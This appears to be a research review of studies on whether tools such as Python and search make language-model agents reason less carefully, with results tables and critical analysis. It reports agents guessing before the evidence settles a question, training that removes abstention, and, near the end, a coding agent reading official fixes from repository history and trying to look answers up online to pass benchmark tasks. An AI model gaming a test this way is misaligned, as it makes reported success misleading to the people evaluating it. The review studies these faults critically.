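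OpenAI's o4-mini came similarly close on a problem about a chess piece that moves like a king but must change columns with every move. The task was to find the most cells the piece can visit on a seven-by-seven board without repeating one. o4-mini noted that every move goes to a neighbouring column. The piece therefore alternates between odd and even columns, and because the even columns have only 21 cells, it can visit at most 43 cells in total. But o4-mini never drew that conclusion. It gave a much weaker bound, asserted that a "sharper" count leads to 43, and wrote that a computer search could find a path of that length.

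### Seven models with and without Python

To find out how common this is, the researchers built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems. They had GPT-5 select problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its selections, and both agreed with about three-quarters of them. Seven models then tried 1,000 of the problems with and without a code interpreter.

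The researchers measured the share of correct final answers. For problems that a model had answered correctly, they also assessed the reasoning in three ways. GPT-5 compared the solutions written with and without Python and chose the one with fewer errors. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. A smaller model trained to grade individual steps scored each solution. In the table, arrows run from the result without Python to the result with it, and all figures are percentages.

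| Model | Correct answers | Judge prefers solution with Python | Reference steps missing | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 41.4 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 45.6 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 50.9 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 44.0 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 47.3 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
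| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 45.4 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 58.6 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 47.6 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, Python raised accuracy by 5.5 points, while the judge preferred the reasoning without Python by 52.4% to 47.6%. The researchers' much larger headline figure, that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often", is the ratio of win rates for GPT-4.1-mini alone, 58.6% to 41.4%. That model also gave slightly fewer correct answers with Python, so the tool seems to have helped it little in any respect.

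For Claude Opus 4, the judge's preference was just as strong in the other direction, towards the solutions with Python, and for o4-mini it leaned slightly the same way. These are the two models whose accuracy rose most. Opus also used Python on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, so heavy use of code does not seem to be enough to spoil a solution in the judge's view.

The step scores are hard to trust. GPT-4.1-mini scored far above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems, and the researchers note that such graders struggle with long reasoning. Opus alone accounts for half of the average drop, yet the judge preferred the solutions it wrote with Python.

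The kinds of error the models made are better evidence for the researchers' view. With Python, nearly all the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more errors of logic, assumption and strategy. The researchers also read 70 solutions that looked especially suspicious on their measures, ten from each model, and found myopia in 54.3%. The share is probably much lower among ordinary solutions.

### Whether the missing reasoning is a fault

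The models may not have been told that a proof was expected. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues publish the judge's instructions but not the models' basic instructions. Their example problems use wording such as "determine" or "compute". A model that only has to supply an answer could reasonably stop after a convincing search, but the judge used criteria adapted from a study of olympiad proofs.

The researchers tried to get more reasoning from GPT-4.1 by adding a sentence to each problem that told it to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions to the ordinary ones with Python 52.7% of the time. The researchers describe this as a rise from 45.6%, but that earlier figure comes from a comparison with solutions written without Python. The share of missing steps fell by only half a point. Accuracy dropped from 27.0% to 25.1%,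 close to the 24.6% that GPT-4.1 achieved without Python, so the instruction removed most of the tool's benefit and improved the reasoning only slightly.

A missing reference step doesn't have to be a gap either. Even without Python, solutions with the right answer lacked 46.2% of the reference steps. Many of those solutions must have taken another route or compressed the argument, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure can penalize valid alternatives. Python raises the figure by 2.6 points. Some of that increase may come from problems that a model could solve only with Python, which are probably harder. If these problems count only towards the average with Python, the share of missing steps could rise even if the model reasoned no differently on the rest.

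Solutions with more tool calls missed more reference steps and had lower step scores, and the judge more often preferred the version without Python. The researchers conclude that heavier reliance on tools makes reasoning worse, but they didn't compare problems of equal difficulty, and models do seem to make more calls on harder problems. In *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026), a model trained to use Python made 0.83 calls per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 2.02 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder contest. Difficulty could easily explain the missing steps and lower scores. It explains the judge's preference less obviously, since the judge compared two solutions to the same problem.

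### Training a model to keep its reasoning

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had more success with training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one output over another. For each pair of solutions, GPT-4.1 wrote the preferred one after being told to treat code as a hint. It then produced the worse one by rewriting parts of the first to rely on the code's output and leave out reasoning. Both solutions reached the same correct answer, so the training depended entirely on a difference that a pass-fail reward ignores.

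The judge preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's solutions with Python 58.2% of the time. Missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, slightly below the level without any tool. Accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 27.0% before training, a difference of six problems in 1,000. The model therefore kept the benefit of Python while explaining its reasoning more fully.

The improvement may be partly stylistic. The instructions for writing the worse solutions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", and a model can learn to avoid those phrases without reasoning any better. Step scores fell from 85.9% to 83.3%, although that grader's verdicts are doubtful.

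### Shorter reasoning with better answers

The models in PYMATH were already trained. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) followed a 32-billion-parameter model as it learned to use Python under a pass-fail reward. The model first imitated worked solutions in which code replaced hand calculation. During reinforcement learning, it then received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with nothing extra for good reasoning or working code.

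During this training, the average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. The share of responses that used code rose to nearly 98%, and the code became almost five times as long. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 40.9% to 67.0%, and on the 2025 exam from 34.5% to 49.3%. The same base model, trained without an interpreter for more than twice as many steps, reached only 40.0% and 36.7%.

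The model's effort fell during training if measured by tokens, but rose if measured by its code. Feng and colleagues think responses shrank because short programs replaced long calculations. PPO, the algorithm they used, favours short successful responses, which could also have contributed. Responses grew slightly again later in training, as the model's programs became more varied and complex and it learned to correct its code after an error message. None of this shows whether the model still justified its answers. The reward depended only on the final answer, which for an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999.

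Some mathematical problems need no justification beyond the answer. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, tested 12 models on 329 problems that ask for an object satisfying a list of constraints, such as a schedule or a coloured graph, or for a statement that no such object exists. A program checked every object the models submitted. If it satisfies the constraints, the answer is complete, however the model found it. (On the 31% of problems with no solution, a model only had to say so, and a guess could count as correct.)

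The models could use Python for up to eight rounds, with software designed for this kind of search. The table shows five of the models. Token counts cover what the model wrote per problem, and call counts include submitting the answer.

| Model | Solved without Python | Solved with Python | Tokens without | Tokens with | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5% | 70.5% | 4,259 | 5,702 | 5.3 |
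| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 16,732 | 4,547 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 11,504 | 8,831 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 9,119 | 4,030 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 47.4% | 66.3% | 51,783 | 9,442 | 4.6 |

Most of these models wrote much less with Python and solved far more problems. Sonnet is the exception on length because Pati and colleagues ran it without extended reasoning, so there was little to cut. It submitted an object that broke a constraint on 175 of the 329 problems without Python, and on 70 with it. Here the tool carried out a search that the model would otherwise have done badly or not at all, so using it doesn't seem to have made the model less diligent.

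Part of the gain for Opus came from finishing more answers within the length limit. Without Python, 128 of its 189 failures were answers that hit the limit, compared with four failures with Python. A better tool leaves more room for the rest of the work, as it does for a coding agent with a limited number of steps.

The repeated calls were useful too. When Pati and colleagues counted only the answers Sonnet submitted within four rounds, its score fell from 70.5% to 33.7%. The models also made more calls when the problems were harder, with 11 of the 12 making fewer calls on an easier version of the test. This is another reason to be careful with the link between tool calls and weak reasoning in PYMATH.

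Python didn't help everyone. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B solved 39.5% without it and 36.5% with it.

### Calls that add nothing

A reward for correct answers doesn't discourage a model from using a tool on problems it could solve without one. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes with the ReTool recipe and tracked how often they called Python on AIME problems. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls during training.

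Accuracy also rose, so some of the additional calls may have helped. To find out, Zeng and colleagues continued training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call in a correct solution. On three sets of problems, the model then averaged 1.7 rounds instead of 5.1, and its average accuracy fell by only about one point, so many of the calls were evidently unnecessary. But accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, so some calls may have helped on hard problems. A larger model made about 60% fewer calls under the penalty and became slightly more accurate.

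Zeng and colleagues argue that rewards based only on the outcome cause the overuse, because any call that raises the chance of success even slightly is worth making if it isn't penalized. That explains calls with a small benefit, but such a reward neither encourages nor discourages calls with no benefit. In those cases, the model may be carrying over a habit that helped on harder problems. Zeng and colleagues also count calls as "unnecessary" when the model can solve the problem alone. But a model that is right nine times in ten could sensibly run a program to check its answer, which would be diligence by the definition used here.

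Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy on easy problems usually fell when models had tools, which suggests that the extra calls were not good checks. They classed a GSM8K problem as easy for a model if the model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts. For six leading models, average accuracy on these problems was 93.2% without tools and 86.4% with them. Choosing the problems by the results without tools exaggerates the drop somewhat, because lucky successes in those attempts inflate only the no-tools average.

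Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, found a larger drop without sorting the problems this way. They gave three models GSM8K problems, most with irrelevant or confusing text added, and let them either reason in words or use a calculator. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% in words and 76.6% with the calculator. The added text doesn't explain the gap, which was wider on the original problems (93.2% against 75.4%).

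The researchers split the difference into three parts by adding one element of tool use at a time. For GPT-4.1-mini, writing answers in the format for tool calls lowered accuracy by 4.0 points. Letting it call a dummy calculator that did nothing useful lowered accuracy by another 37.9 points, and replacing the dummy with a real calculator restored 27.8. The researchers call the losses a "tool-use tax". Its size is uncertain, because a model that relies on a broken calculator will do badly for reasons that don't apply to a working one. But the overall loss of 14.1 points doesn't depend on the dummy. Of the problems that GPT-4.1-mini solved with the real calculator but not with the dummy, it could also solve 95.4% in words.

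The most common fault in the models' wrong solutions to these problems was making too few successful tool calls to complete the calculation. When Zhang and colleagues added a small program that could make a model take another step when it was about to answer, the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 50.6% to 69.1%. This suggests that the model had been skipping necessary work rather than saving effort. The other two models gained much less, and even Qwen3-4B scored higher than 69.1% without a tool. The experiment itself included no pass-fail training that could have caused the fault, which may only reflect difficulty with the format.

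Agents that search for facts also make needless calls. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine, using a reward for exactly correct answers. They picked questions that a model answered correctly early in training with two searches or fewer. After 220 more training steps, the model searched more on the same questions, and on some of them the extra results misled it into a wrong answer. Some increase was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the model initially made few searches.

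To fix this, they had the model attempt each training question both with and without search. If it could answer without searching, they trained it to imitate an attempt that did so. If it needed search, they trained it to imitate the correct attempt with the fewest searches. On multi-step questions, the average fell from 3.2 searches to 2.6 and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 46.8%. A rival method that penalized searches in the reward cut the average to 2.1, but accuracy fell to 41.3%. A model can therefore make both needless and necessary calls in the same training run, and a penalty that doesn't distinguish between them reduces both.

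### Taking the tool away

If a model relies on Python for reasoning it could once do itself, it should struggle when Python is unavailable. Fang and Sun tested this with two versions of a model. They trained both to use Python with GRPO, but penalized one for calling it. The penalty applied only to correct solutions, and only on problems the model solved in more than a fifth of its attempts. Fang and Sun also limited the penalty's influence when every attempt passed, to keep it from dominating training.

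With Python available, the penalty almost eliminated calls on grade-school problems and reduced them moderately on the AIME. These are the results for the version with seven billion parameters:

| Problems | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Calls, no penalty | Calls, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.0% | 92.8% | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| AMC 2023 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.8% | 37.1% | 2.02 | 1.45 |
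| AIME 2025 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 2.01 | 1.57 |

When Fang and Sun disabled Python, the model trained with the penalty was 4.8 points more accurate on the 2024 AIME than the one trained without it. They conclude that the penalty made the model learn to do reasoning that it would otherwise have left to the tool. However, the model trained with the penalty was already about three points ahead when both could use Python, so removing the tool widened the gap by less than two points on an exam with only 30 problems.

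The method of disabling Python may also have favoured the model with the penalty. Any attempt to run code produced a message saying that the budget was exhausted and the model should carry on reasoning. A model in the habit of calling Python would use more of its 4,096 tokens on programs that never ran, so it could do worse even if it reasoned just as well. The test measures how well a model copes without Python, but not how carefully it treats Python's output when the tool is available. Testing that would require giving the model some false results.

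Fang and Sun also applied their penalty to a model that answers factual questions with a search engine. Accuracy rose slightly, but the average number of searches per question fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. They suggest that training may have been too short for the penalty to take full effect, and that factual questions need outside information more often than mathematics problems need code.

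## Search agents with better retrieval

A search agent answers a question by writing queries, reading what the retriever returns and deciding whether to search again. Researchers can swap in a better retriever without changing the model, so they can test directly whether better tools lead agents to work less.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 830 questions that are hard to answer even with web search. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Student annotators had marked the documents that support each answer, about six per question. The weak retriever, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The strong one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, uses a language model to match queries and documents by meaning. When the query was the whole question, the top five results contained on average 1.2% of the supporting documents with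 BM25 and 14.5% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

In the table, arrows run from the weak retriever to the strong one. The last column gives the share of an answer's cited documents that supported it.

| Model | Correct answers | Searches per question | Supporting documents found | Citations that support the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 10.4 → 8.7 | 16.4% → 36.9% | 37.0% → 58.5% |
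| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 25.9 → 24.0 | 56.6% → 73.2% | 86.7% → 91.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 23.2 → 21.7 | 61.7% → 79.0% | 71.8% → 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 11.2 → 10.2 | 23.0% → 50.8% | 35.1% → 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% → 28.7% | 7.4 → 6.0 | 22.8% → 35.3% | 52.1% → 64.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% → 42.9% | 19.5 → 18.4 | 35.5% → 52.6% | 50.8% → 60.8% |
| Search-R1 (32B) | 3.9% → 10.4% | 1.8 → 1.7 | 2.6% → 10.2% | – |

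All seven proprietary models in the study (the table shows five) searched 6% to 19% less with the strong retriever. They also answered far more questions correctly and found more of the supporting documents. Search-R1, an open model trained with a pass-fail reward for exactly correct answers, hardly searched with either retriever.

The better citations don't show that the models took more care. A model that cited its search results at random would also cite more supporting documents if its results contained more of them.

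GPT-4.1 could still have gained a lot from further evidence when it stopped searching. Given all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, but with the strong retriever it found only 37% of those documents and made fewer searches than before. Longer searches seem to help. With the strong retriever, the smaller model gpt-oss-20B made 1.9 searches per question at low effort and 23.9 at high effort, and its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%, though it also reasoned more at high effort.

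Another improvement made GPT-4.1 search more. The agents normally saw only the first 512 tokens of each document, so Chen and colleagues added a tool for opening whole documents. With it, GPT-4.1 opened 1.9 documents per question. Its searches per question rose from 8.7 to 10.0, and its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

### Why better retrieval shortens the average search

An agent tends to keep searching when it fails to find an answer, so a long search often means the agent is struggling. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared six open-weight agents, all with the strong retriever, on the same 830 questions. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33.

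Differences between questions can't explain this pattern. On questions that some agents answered correctly and others didn't, the correct agents made 14 fewer searches on average and found 54 percentage points more of the documents that contain the answer. Liu, Mao and colleagues don't conclude that searching less improves answers, since an agent may search for a long time because it is failing.

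Each agent's wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as its correct ones. A better retriever turns some failures into successes, which would lower the average number of searches even if the agent never changed how it decides to stop. Suppose a failed run takes twice as many searches as a successful one. If a share $a$ of runs succeed and each success takes $s$ searches, the average is

$$a s + (1-a)\,2s = s\,(2-a).$$

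GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% with the strong retriever, so $2-a$ falls from 1.44 to 1.30, a drop of 10%. Its searches fell by only 6%. The same calculation also overestimates the saving for o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but underestimates it for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is only a rough check, because the assumption about failed runs comes from different models, but it suggests that for five of the seven proprietary models, the whole saving could come from failing less often.

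Liu, Mao and colleagues also found that between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches, depending on the agent, returned no new supporting document. These figures probably overstate the waste, because the annotators marked only documents that support the right answer. A search that rules out a rival answer can be part of diligent work, but it would usually count as unproductive.

### Search faults under a pass-fail reward

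These comparisons don't show whether pass-fail training affects how agents search. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, with three and seven billion parameters, to answer questions from Wikipedia, using a pass-fail reward for exact answers. They then counted three kinds of fault: answering without any search, repeating a query, and sending a malformed or meaningless one.

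The smaller model committed at least one of these faults in 23.4% of its runs. It answered 19.8% of questions correctly in those runs and 52.0% in the others. Harder questions may account for part of the gap, because a model is more likely to repeat a query when it is struggling. The faults also explain only a minority of failed searches. They occurred in a third of the cases where the smaller model didn't retrieve the right answer, and in a fifth of the cases where the larger model didn't.

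The same reward left the models both skipping searches, which is too little work, and repeating queries, which is wasted work, so it didn't simply train them to stop early.

The researchers' fix splits training into two stages. In the first, the model gets a reward of 1 if any document it retrieves contains the right answer, regardless of the answer it gives. In the second, it gets a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer, as before. For the smaller model, faults fell to 7.0% of runs, and average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 33.6% to 36.3%. The larger model's accuracy rose from 39.6% to 41.8%.

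Both stages use pass-fail rewards, so the improvement doesn't come from scoring searches on a scale. The first stage sets a pass mark for the search itself, and faults fell to 14.6% in that stage. They then halved in the second stage, when the reward again depended only on the answer. Searching can therefore improve under a pass-fail reward on the answer if the agent already searches well when that training begins.

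Combining the two rewards in a single stage worked less well, with an average accuracy of 35.0%, and subtracting a penalty for faults in the first stage also worked less well, at 34.7%. The first stage also had to end early because, after about 50 training steps, the model's own answers suddenly got worse even as it kept getting better at retrieving the answer.

### Answering while several answers remain possible

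An agent can also search without mistakes and still answer too soon. To measure this, researchers need to know how far the agent's evidence settles the question, which is difficult on the open web but possible in a simulated game. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three image-reading models on visual puzzles and simulated kitchen tasks. For the puzzles, a program could usually calculate the exact probability of each possible answer from what the agent had seen.

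In one task, an object is hidden under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups one at a time. If the first two cups are empty, the object is equally likely to be under either of the others. Sin and colleagues instructed the models to answer only when the evidence identified the answer, and had them list, before each action, the answers they still thought possible. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the list still contained several answers, the untrained models answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

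An agent that maximised its reward for correct answers would lift another cup when two were left, because a guess would be right only half the time and lifting one more cup would reveal the answer. The outcome reward in the study shrank slightly with every step, but not nearly enough to make guessing worthwhile.

The habit persisted even after training with that reward. In the table, an answer is early if the agent gave it before its best answer reached a probability of 95% or, in the kitchen tasks, before it had seen everything the task required. The figures are shares of all runs.

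| Model | Early answers: untrained | Early answers: outcome reward | Early answers: evidence reward | Correct with enough evidence: untrained | Correct with enough evidence: outcome reward | Correct with enough evidence: evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.0% | 72.0% | 39.3% | 17.8% | 21.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.3% | 88.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 9.3% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 84.7% | 42.0% | 11.8% | 11.2% | 34.2% |

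The outcome reward made early answers at most three percentage points more common. The models already answered too soon, and training didn't correct this. One reason is that the reward couldn't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-supported answer. Another is that GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts at a task when all of them fail, and by the end of training this happened in 19% to 53% of groups.

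The researchers' remedy is the evidence reward in the table, which scores each action by what the evidence justifies, so guessing between two cups gets a very low score even if the guess is right. After this training, the models answered on at most 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list still contained several answers. They were also 17.1 points more accurate on average than the untrained models. The whole gain came from gathering more evidence, because with the same amount of evidence their answers were no more accurate than before.

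Rewarding only the accuracy of the list, without scoring the decision to answer, didn't help. With the full remedy, two of the models ended about 9% of runs without an answer, up from about 1% before training. The remedy also needs a simulator that can determine what the evidence justifies, and a search engine can't do that.

Larger models also stop too soon. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on updating the documentation of software projects. In 33.1% of submissions, the agent stopped before finding decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, it edited the first suitable page and left others out of date. The agents explored code and documents on a computer rather than using a search engine, and the study didn't examine how their training affected this behavior.

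### Copies that end the search early

On the web, many pages may repeat a claim while only one contains the evidence for it. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested how this repetition affects search agents. They used questions that require two or more steps over Wikipedia. For each question, they added up to eight paraphrases of a short false claim that answered it directly to the collection and kept the original evidence there. An agent could make up to four searches and saw three passages each time.

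Adding eight copies of a false answer to the search collection made models switch to that answer on between 58% and 73% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. This range covers five untrained models and seven agents trained with reinforcement learning. The copies displaced other documents from the top results, and agents stopped searching when they saw an answer. Search-R1 averaged 2.5 searches per question on the ordinary collection and 1.9 with the copies added.

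Agents gave the false answer much less often when they had retrieved the original evidence. The researchers examined three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, one of them untrained, on questions each had answered correctly without copies. With eight copies present, the agents gave the false answer in 25% to 34% of runs that had retrieved the evidence, and in 70% to 85% of runs that hadn't. The share of runs that retrieved the evidence fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight.

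The researchers then repeated the experiment with copies of a true claim. Search-R1 again stopped after 1.9 searches, but accuracy across the untrained models and Search-R1 rose from 17–26% to 48–57%. The agents stopped just as early when the copies were false, and then only 5–9% of their answers were correct. Higher accuracy with fewer searches would look like the benefit of a better retriever on an ordinary benchmark, but it can occur even when the agent has stopped looking for evidence.

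### What training changed

Exact-match training made the model clearly worse at abstaining when it should. Yang and colleagues deleted the original evidence, so the right response was to abstain. The untrained seven-billion-parameter model abstained 47% of the time. After at most 100 steps of exact-match training, it abstained between 3% and 14% of the time, depending on the training run.

The reward explains this. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ and a right one still earns 1. An agent that is right with probability $p$ then gains from answering only if

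$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the agent should always answer. The researchers used $\lambda = 0.1$, which still favours answering when the probability of being correct is above about 9%. That threshold would rise to 50% with $\lambda = 1$.

However, the untrained models were not good at determining when to abstain. All the models tested abstained only five to ten percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. Much of the abstention that training removed was therefore unnecessary.

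It is less clear that exact-match training made agents search less carefully. The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter model. The collection contained eight false copies in every column except the last, for which the researchers had deleted the evidence. The third row shows results with their remedy.

| Training | Changed a correct answer to the false one | Found the original evidence | Correct answers | Abstained when evidence was missing |
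|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Exact-match reward | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

The exact-match agent switched to the false answer more often than the untrained model, but it also found the original evidence about twice as often. In a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, exact-match training reduced switching from 70.0% to 66.7%.

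EchoSpec training starts with imitation. A larger model, given hints about where the evidence is, produces examples of searching past the copies. The agent learns from those examples without seeing the hints. It then trains with reinforcement learning on collections that may contain true copies, false copies, altered evidence or none. The agent earns 1 for a right answer if it found the original evidence and 0.25 if it didn't. It also receives a bonus for finding the evidence and loses 0.1 for a wrong answer.

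The lower reward for unsupported answers mattered little, since the agent switched to false answers about as often when the researchers gave the full reward for every right answer. The imitation stage mattered much more. An agent trained with a penalty for wrong answers but without that stage switched 69.4% of the time, no better than with the exact-match reward. As in the study by Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning worked better once the agent had learned to look for evidence. An agent that accepted the first claim it saw in the training collections would also often be wrong, so training discouraged that shortcut.

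Making an agent search more is not enough. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to continue for at least three turns, it still gave the false answer on 55.5% of the questions it had answered correctly without copies. Even the EchoSpec agent missed the original evidence about three-quarters of the time, and it abstained less often than the untrained model when the evidence was missing.

### Searching on after the source has failed

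Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* that most agents don't quickly give up on a search tool that returns nothing useful, which suggests that these agents aren't simply trying to save effort. They gave agents eight actions to answer a question and, in some runs, replaced every search result with a paragraph about something else. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked whether each result was useful.

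The agents whose judgments the researchers recorded called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them unprompted. When the researchers made it answer, it was right on 114.

Some of this persistence was reasonable. The basic instructions left out the eight-action limit and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so the agents had no stated reason to stop. When Zhang and colleagues added that information, the smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last action. With 16 actions, they waited until the sixteenth to answer and made about twice as many calls without getting more questions right. Agents that were told how many useless results they had seen in a row didn't use that count to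 decide when to stop, either.

Agents succeeded more often when software decided when they should stop searching. After an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software allowed it only to answer. Success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over sources that worked, failed or recovered. The extra answers came largely from memory, so the rule saved pointless searches but did not make the answers better supported.

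On a failing source, Search-R1 gave up after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its whole budget on 45%. Pass-fail training had not given it a consistent tendency to search too little or too much.

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, made search results worse more gradually, and their experiment can be read in reverse as a test of better retrieval. A language model wrote a document in response to each query, and the researchers controlled how often these documents were relevant, factually correct and from a source that looked trustworthy. They changed one of these qualities at a time for 12 systems. As the share of documents with that quality rose from 0% to 100%, average accuracy rose from 30% to 66%, and a combined measure of tokens and searches fell by almost half on average.

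When every retrieved document was irrelevant, GPT-5 models mostly abstained or searched until they ran out of calls, while Search-R1 gave a confident wrong answer 79.2% of the time, up from 19.5% with good documents. Search-R1 was still trying, since its average cost nearly doubled on the worst documents, but it did not treat the lack of evidence as a reason to abstain. One would expect this from a reward that gives no credit for abstaining.

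Rousseau and colleagues suggest that narrow rewards make agents brittle, but Search-R1 also differs from the GPT-5 models in size and in the rest of its training. DR-Tulu, which learned from detailed criteria for its reports instead of exact matches, gave confident wrong answers 59.1% of the time when every document was false.

### When a shorter search misses evidence

Many of these results fit a stopping rule in which the agent searches until something looks like an answer. An agent following this rule stops early when it finds good results or repeated claims, but never stops because a source is failing. This is close to Simon's satisficing, with a low standard for what is satisfactory. The rule doesn't explain why some agents guess before they have seen any answer.

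An agent that follows this rule can safely search less when the first plausible answer comes with the evidence for it. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-5 made 1.5 fewer searches with the strong retriever and found 79% of the supporting documents instead of 62%. But when the collection contained copied claims, Search-R1 made about 0.5 fewer searches and usually missed the one passage that could have corrected it. Distinguishing these cases requires checking what the agent had read when it answered, because both involve fewer searches and accuracy can't separate them if the copied claims happen to be true.

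Long searches also have some value that averages don't show. Liu, Mao and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have preserved at most 86% to 92% of correct answers, depending on the agent. The rest came from runs that first found a document containing the answer after the twentieth search.

An agent rewarded for exact answers gets the same reward whether it copies the answer from the top result or traces it to its source. If better retrievers put the right answer at the top more often, training with them should reinforce copying more often, unless some training questions have a wrong answer in the top result. Chen and colleagues list the effect of retriever quality on training as an open question. Their experiment changed the retriever only after training, so it shows how trained agents respond to better search results but not what agents would learn by training with them.

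## Coding agents that look up the fix or keep checking

Researchers build many coding benchmarks from bugs that programmers have already fixed. An agent with access to the project's history or the web can look for the fix, much as a search agent looks for an answer. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found that how often one agent did this depended heavily on a setting that users control.

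They ran eight models on four benchmarks and changed only the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks as it works. For one benchmark, they used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which is similar to SWE-bench Verified but harder. Its original environment included the repository's later history, which could contain the official fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh, the highest setting they tried for it.

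Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked the web except for sites that supply software packages. The agent still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh effort, but the restrictions blocked these attempts. The table shows how many tasks it solved in each environment.

| Effort setting | Solved, original environment | Solved, corrected environment |
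|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Low | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| Medium | 72.7% | 56.8% |
| High | 72.7% | 61.4% |
| Xhigh | 77.3% | 59.1% |

In the original environment, raising reasoning effort from low to xhigh increased the solve rate by 16 percentage points. In the corrected one, the agent solved 26 of the 44 tasks at both settings, so the whole gain may have come from looking up fixes. But these are single runs on a small set of tasks, and the gap between the environments was widest with reasoning off, so it doesn't grow steadily with effort.

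More effort can still help when there is no fix to copy. In the corrected environment, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 54.5% of tasks at low effort and 72.7% at its highest setting. Sun and colleagues also analysed published runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 original programming tasks. With up to two tries per task, GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6% at low effort and 79.9% at xhigh.

### More work, but less of its own

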